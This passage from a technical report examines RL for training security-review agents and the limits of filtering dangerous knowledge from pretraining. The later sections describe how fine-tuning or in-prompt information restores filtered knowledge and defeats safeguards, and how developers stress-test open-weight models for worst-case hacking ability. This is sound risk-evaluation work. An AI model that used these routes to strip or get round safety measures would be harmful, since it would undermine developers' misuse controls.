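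The experiment is feasible at a small scale, since Bansal and colleagues pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model for their study of RL. A model of that size might fail at long agent tasks regardless of its pretraining data, so the tasks would have to be short programs with a strict grader. Even if RL failed to teach the missing class to this model, a larger one might still work it out from related classes. Repeating the experiment with a model several times larger would show whether better models need less exposure to a class for RL to succeed.

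## What follows for training and limiting security agents

Suppose a company's security team wants to train an agent to review code before release. The team has an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download and change), a sandbox with a strict grader, and enough computing power for 2,000 groups of 16 rollouts on each kind of flaw. It starts with the two measurements Qu proposed, sampling complete reviews and testing each primitive alone. The results below are invented.

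| Flaw | Complete reviews that find it | Success on the weakest primitive | What to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing check in a simple program | 50 of 1,000 | 95% | RL |
| Missing check in a background job | 0 of 1,000 | 90% | Easier tasks or demonstrations |
| Lost permission rule in an in-house framework | 0 of 1,000 | 3% | Documents |

### A flaw the model already finds

The model finds the missing check in a simple program in 5% of attempts. If the rate is similar for every program, a group of 16 rollouts has a 56% chance of containing a success, so the budget would yield about 1,120 groups with at least one success. In Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' text games, about 80 such groups were enough in 90% of runs. RL alone is therefore a reasonable first choice.

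However, the team should check each program's rate separately. If the 5% average comes from a few programs the model always solves and many it never solves, the model will learn nothing from GRPO.

The team could also skip training and run the agent 20 times on each program, which would find the flaw 64% of the time. That works well if an automated check can confirm the findings. In ordinary code review, nobody knows the answer in advance, so a person might have to read 20 reports to find a good one. Much of RL's value here is that it saves reviewers this work.

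RL may also damage the model's other abilities less than supervised fine-tuning does. Bansal and colleagues found that fine-tuning on worked mathematics solutions lowered average scores on six non-mathematical benchmarks by 4 to 8 percentage points, while RL left them almost unchanged.

The best security evidence for this choice comes from Normann and colleagues' agent, which learned to solve two machines reliably, but it had already learned from demonstrations.

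### Known parts but no complete solution

The model handles every primitive needed for the background-job flaw, but it never found the flaw in 1,000 attempts. Its true success rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, the RL budget would yield about 94 useful groups, which might be enough. If the rate were one in 100,000, the budget would probably yield none. The team should therefore sample another 10,000 attempts before paying for demonstrations. At a 0.3% success rate, those attempts would produce about 30 successes, and they would cost less than a third as much as the planned RL run.

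If the model still finds nothing, the team can make the task easier by putting the web page and the background job next to each other in one short file. If the model then finds the flaw in 8% of attempts, 74% of groups will contain a success, and RL can begin. The team can later move the job to a separate file and then to a separate service.

The easier programs should still require the agent to follow a user's identity from one place to another. More practice on single pages would resemble Yuan and colleagues' RL on single functions, which did not teach their model to combine functions.

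The alternative is to fine-tune on complete reviews written by experts or a stronger model, which may not take many examples. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026) describes a competitive reasoning model made by fine-tuning on only 1,000 worked solutions. Yang argues that a model can't learn mathematics from 1,000 questions, so the ability must already have been in the pretrained weights. Similarly, 1,000 reviews might show the agent how to connect a page to a job, but they would be a poor way to teach it an unfamiliar field.

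Most of the evidence for this approach comes from string functions and puzzles. Demonstrations helped Normann and colleagues' agent with a security task, but the original model could already solve many of the machines. Their result therefore does not show that demonstrations can let a model reach a kind of solution it could not reach before.

### A missing primitive

The third flaw involves a web framework that only this company uses. Each page takes its permission rule from its folder, so moving a page to another folder can remove its protection. The model answers only 3% of questions about this rule correctly, which is unsurprising because no public text describes it.

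Before training, the team should put the framework's manual in the prompt and repeat the 1,000 attempts. If the model now finds the flaw in, say, 20% of them, the manual evidently contains what the model lacked, and the model can use it. The team can then run RL with the manual always in the prompt, or try to train its contents into the weights. If the manual makes no difference, the team should look for another missing primitive or write worked reviews, because training on the manual alone would probably not help either.

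RL without the manual could still succeed if the model happened to guess the rule and act on it. But in two experiments with artificial tasks, Zhang and colleagues' models failed to learn school problems they had seen rarely or never, and Qu's models that had learned only one of two operations kept scoring zero. Ovadia and colleagues' security models improved after training on documents, but they may have learned the facts before that training.

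### Training on a small set of documents

A manual may contain only a few thousand words, which is too little for ordinary next-token training. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) notes that models typically need to see a fact in hundreds or thousands of different forms to learn it. Its method, EntiGraph, uses a second language model to write these forms from a small set of documents.

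EntiGraph first asks the second model to list the important people, places and concepts in a document. For each pair and each group of three, it then asks for a text, based on the document, about how they are related. If the framework's manual contains 20 concepts, there are 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. At 500 tokens per text, this would produce 665,000 tokens.

Yang and colleagues tested EntiGraph by using GPT-4 to expand 265 articles and short books from 1.3 million tokens to 455 million, or about 1.7 million per document. They trained Llama 3 8B on the synthetic text and then tested it on four-choice questions without showing it the documents. Its accuracy rose from 39.5% to 56.2%, and each doubling of the synthetic text added roughly the same amount.

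Simpler methods worked less well. Training on the original documents made the model worse. Repeated paraphrasing helped, but accuracy rose so slowly that the researchers stopped at 38 million tokens. For the security team, this suggests that texts relating the permission rule to things such as folders, background jobs and login sessions would be more useful than many versions of the same definition.

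After training, Llama 3 8B answered more of the questions correctly than GPT-4 did without the documents (51.3%), which suggests that the smaller model did learn from the documents. This comparison addresses a concern Yang raises, that some of the gain may have come from GPT-4's own abilities, since GPT-4 is much stronger than Llama 3 8B.

EntiGraph cannot supply facts that the documents don't imply. In Yang and colleagues' simplified model, each document contains links between concepts. If one passage links A to B and another links B to C, a synthetic text can state the link between A and C, but more synthetic text will not connect A to C if no chain of links does. So if a manual never mentions what happens when a page moves, expanding it would not teach the agent that rule.

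### Documents, demonstrations, distillation or retrieval

The team could also leave the weights unchanged and retrieve the documents when the agent needs them. Yang and colleagues tested this with the same questions. Retrieval raised the original Llama model's score to 60.4%, a larger gain than EntiGraph training produced. The EntiGraph model with retrieval scored 62.6%, so storing the knowledge in the weights added little when the documents were available.

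The test favoured retrieval, however. Each question named the article and its author, and the search system placed the right article among its top eight results 99.6% of the time. A security agent with no knowledge of object references would have no basis for searching for them. Retrieval is more reliable if the harness supplies the relevant document every time, as the team could do with the framework's manual.

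Distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger one, can help when the stronger model already has the missing knowledge. The student usually copies the teacher's answers, but in on-policy distillation it writes its own and the teacher supplies better probabilities for each token, much as SDPO does with a single model. *RL Starts before RL* (2026) reports that on-policy distillation at first improved average scores on eight benchmarks by 0.54 percentage points. After the models with and without distillation had both been through RL, the distilled model led by 7.28 points. For the in-house framework, the teacher would also need the manual.

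| Method | Material | Measured result | When the documents are removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntiGraph (Yang and colleagues) | 1.3 million tokens, expanded to 455 million | 39.5% → 56.2% | The gain remains |
| Demonstrations (Normann and colleagues) | 2,000 successful attempts | 40.8% → 79.2% | The gain remains |
| On-policy distillation (*RL Starts before RL*) | A teacher model | 7.28 points ahead after RL | The gain remains |
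| Retrieval (Yang and colleagues) | 1.3 million tokens | 39.5% → 60.4% | Accuracy returns to 39.5% |

The results come from different models and tasks, so they don't show which method is best for security. Only EntiGraph and retrieval were compared on the same questions, which tested reading comprehension. An agent that can state the permission rule may still fail to apply it in a review, so the team would probably need demonstrations or RL afterwards.

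Methods that change the weights can also make a model forget. Developers usually reduce this by mixing general text into the new material. Yang and colleagues did so with EntiGraph, and *RedSage* (2026), which describes a security model, used general educational text at a rate of 30%. *RedSage* also added 28,637 selected documents (about 150 million tokens), including security frameworks, tool manuals and accounts of penetration tests. These accounts may be particularly useful for a rare vulnerability class because they show how people found flaws.

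Retrieval causes no forgetting and is easier to update. If the company changes its permission rule, the team can replace the manual in minutes, but a model trained on the old one may keep applying the old rule.

### Filtering knowledge out of pretraining

If RL can't teach a basic skill that the model didn't learn in pretraining, a developer could limit misuse by removing dangerous knowledge from the pretraining data. This would matter most for open-weight models, because the developer can't control how people use them after release.

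O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, and for some they filtered out documents about topics relevant to biological weapons. Their strongest filter removed any document containing at least two blocklisted terms, about 8% of the documents. The filtered models scored near chance on one test of the removed knowledge, with no apparent loss of general ability.

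The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge in the filtered models, but it quickly weakened the safeguards in the others.

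Such an attack requires little computing power. It took about 17 hours on two GPUs. O'Brien and colleagues think good training text would be harder to obtain, since the dataset they used, together with its companion datasets and tests, cost over $200,000 to make.

Supplying the information in the prompt was much more effective. The filtered models did well on 1,000 questions that each came with a scientific abstract containing the answer. A safeguard called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of unwanted topics, made this harder. But no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning together with information in the prompt.

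O'Brien and colleagues did not use RL, so they did not directly test whether it could restore what they had filtered out. Their models answered questions and did not act as agents.

### How well filtering lasts

Later experiments suggest that filtering works better when it targets individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used both methods to remove medical knowledge from models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Filtering whole documents left the largest model about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one-thirtieth of the computing power. Filtering individual medical words and phrases reduced that fraction to about one seven-thousandth.

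One explanation is that models can learn a subject from fragments in documents about something else. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, which picked up some French from short phrases in English documents. A security filter might likewise remove every article about authorization flaws but miss thousands of code comments such as "check the owner here."

Token filtering also lasted longer than document filtering or unlearning (further training to suppress knowledge). Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models on medical articles until they matched the unfiltered model. The model trained with medical tokens removed needed 13 times as many tokens as the unlearned model. The document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many as the unlearned model, a much smaller difference than O'Brien and colleagues found with another topic and other safeguards.

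In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further by both filtering out medical text and training against it during pretraining. To match an unfiltered model, their 1-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical text as one trained with filtering alone.

Slow recovery does not prove that knowledge is absent, however. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes a way to rewrite some of a model's attention weights without changing its output. Applying it to the *Deep Ignorance* models reversed the order in which two of them recovered under fine-tuning, although their training data had not changed. Some of the resistance may therefore come from how a model's weights are arranged rather than from missing knowledge.

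*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) introduces GRAM, a method that trains a small removable module for each specialised topic, and compares it with ordinary filtering. The researchers trained 800-million-parameter models on 16 billion tokens of general text, code and scientific papers. They treated four specialised topics separately, including cybersecurity, which had about 40 million tokens of research papers.

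Across the four topics, removing a GRAM module worked about as well as filtering, and both resisted fine-tuning better than unlearning did. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, filtering affected the removed topics more as model size increased. But the fine-tuning attack used only about half a million tokens, roughly 600 times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues used. Roland and colleagues expect larger attacks to restore some of the knowledge. They also measured how well the models predicted text, and a model that predicts security papers badly might still find flaws in code.

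### Why security knowledge is harder to remove

Security knowledge overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. Any tutorial on building a website explains the primitives behind a missing authorization check. Filtering all such material out of the training data would make the model worse at programming, but most of the primitives would remain if the filter removed only articles about attacks.

In another experiment, Roland and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories but left out stories about deadlines. The model still predicted deadline stories as well as an ordinary model 65% of the way through training, because other stories had taught it much of what it needed.

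Results from recent frontier models are consistent with this. Anthropic says it did not train Claude Opus 5 specifically for security tasks, and attributes the model's security skills to general improvement. According to Quartz (2026), Opus 5 found vulnerabilities in 79.4% of cases in Anthropic's tests, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. But it turned its findings into working exploits in only 4 challenges, compared with 13 for Mythos 5.

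This may mean finding flaws depends mostly on understanding code, while exploiting them requires more specialised skill. If so, developers could limit a model's ability to exploit flaws without making it much worse at reviewing code. But leaving out security training is different from removing security text from pretraining, and the two models may differ in many other ways.

Anthropic also tried to limit an earlier model, Opus 4.7. ITPro quotes the company as saying it experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's security capabilities during training. The blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, judged these capabilities similar to Opus 4.6's, although the newer model was better overall. Opus 4.7 still solved every machine in Normann and colleagues' privilege-escalation test, so it kept considerable ability despite whatever Anthropic did.

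Filtering also takes knowledge away from defenders. Knowing that users can change a message number helps an attacker read other people's messages, but it also helps a programmer see where to add a check. A developer who hosts a model could use GRAM to keep the security module active for trusted customers and switch it off for everyone else. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving only trusted users access to a database of the filtered information.

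*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes keeping dangerous sentences in the training data and placing a special marker before them. The model then learns to answer dangerous questions when the marker is present and refuse them when it is not. The paper reports that this also works for cybersecurity. But the knowledge stays in the weights, so for open-weight models this approach gives up the main advantage of filtering.

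*Position* (2026) adds the political objection that methods for keeping dangerous knowledge out of models could also help censors remove historical events or unwelcome opinions.

Even a successful filter would not keep knowledge from an agent that can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search tool directly, so a model that only repeats what it finds adds little danger. This is less reassuring for security agents, which can immediately apply what they read to thousands of programs. People can also write their own training documents and demonstrations, as the security team did for its framework.

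O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works best against precise knowledge found in only a small part of it. In security, that might include how an obscure industrial device works or a specialised exploitation technique. Filtering would probably be much less effective against a broad vulnerability class such as missing authorization checks.

### Forecasting capability after reinforcement learning

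The security team and a developer who wants to limit misuse would both like to know what RL will achieve before anyone runs it. If RL only sharpened existing abilities, they could estimate the most it would achieve by measuring the base model's pass@k at large k.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to RL for language models, recommends drawing more than k attempts and calculating pass@k from all of them, because a single batch of k gives a noisy result. If c of n attempts succeed, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, the standard estimate is

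pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

With 3 successes in 1,000 attempts, the estimated pass@100 is about 27%. The same attempts also give estimates of pass@1 and pass@10.

Some evidence suggests that such estimates are useful. Bansal and colleagues found that models with a higher pass@k before RL generally had a higher pass@k afterwards. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) proposes using pass@k at large k to choose among fine-tuned mathematics models before RL. The security team could use it the same way to choose between two sets of demonstrations. But a measure that ranks models correctly may not show how much RL can improve any of them.

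The idea of a limit fits factual recall best. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) compared models before and after RL on factual questions. The RL-trained models did much better with up to 64 attempts, but the difference shrank as the number of attempts approached 256. The paper concludes that RL mostly makes facts the model already learned easier to recall and adds few new ones.

Sampling the base model many times is a less reliable way to judge what RL can achieve on tasks that require many steps. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports that RL improved results on a mathematics competition by 8.3% with 8 attempts but only 1.2% with 128. On one programming benchmark, the improvement was still 5% with 128 attempts. The paper attributes this difference to competition answers being easier to guess. Finding and demonstrating a security flaw is more like the programming benchmark, so sampling the base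 model may understate what RL can achieve.

A small k makes this worse. *KARL* (2026) trained an agent to search documents for answers. After three rounds of RL, two attempts by the trained agent did better than sixteen by the original model, and *KARL* takes this as evidence that RL does more than sharpen existing abilities. But a model that solves a question in 17% of attempts still has a 5% chance of failing sixteen times in a row, so the original model might have found many of the "new" solutions with more attempts.

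First-attempt scores can be even more misleading. In *RL Starts before RL*, the distilled models scored almost the same as the originals before RL but much higher afterwards. On one competition, they went from scoring below the originals to scoring above them.

The result also depends on how long RL runs. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that success at the largest k fell sharply during the first 160 steps of one run, then slowly rose. Someone who stopped at step 160 might have concluded that RL could only narrow the model's range.

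A forecast will also be too low if later training adds something the original test lacked, such as a manual, easier practice tasks, partial credit or better tools. Practice on pairs of functions had this effect in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, and partial credit had it in Sun and colleagues' puzzles.

An overly pessimistic forecast wastes the security team's money on unnecessary demonstrations, but it could be dangerous for a developer deciding whether to release a model. A model that fails a harmful task in all 1,000 attempts could still have a success rate of 0.3%. At that rate, someone with enough computing power for 100,000 groups of 16 rollouts would get about 4,700 groups with at least one success to train on. The developer should therefore repeat the test with relevant documents in the prompt, and with part of the solution already supplied.

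A developer can also run the training itself. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss. OpenAI used RL on security contests to make the model as good at hacking as it could. The model still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below its "High" level of security risk, and this contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. Such a test measures the effect of RL directly, but only for the tasks, tools and budget that the developer tried. People who download the model can keep training it for years, with better tasks and tools and a larger budget.
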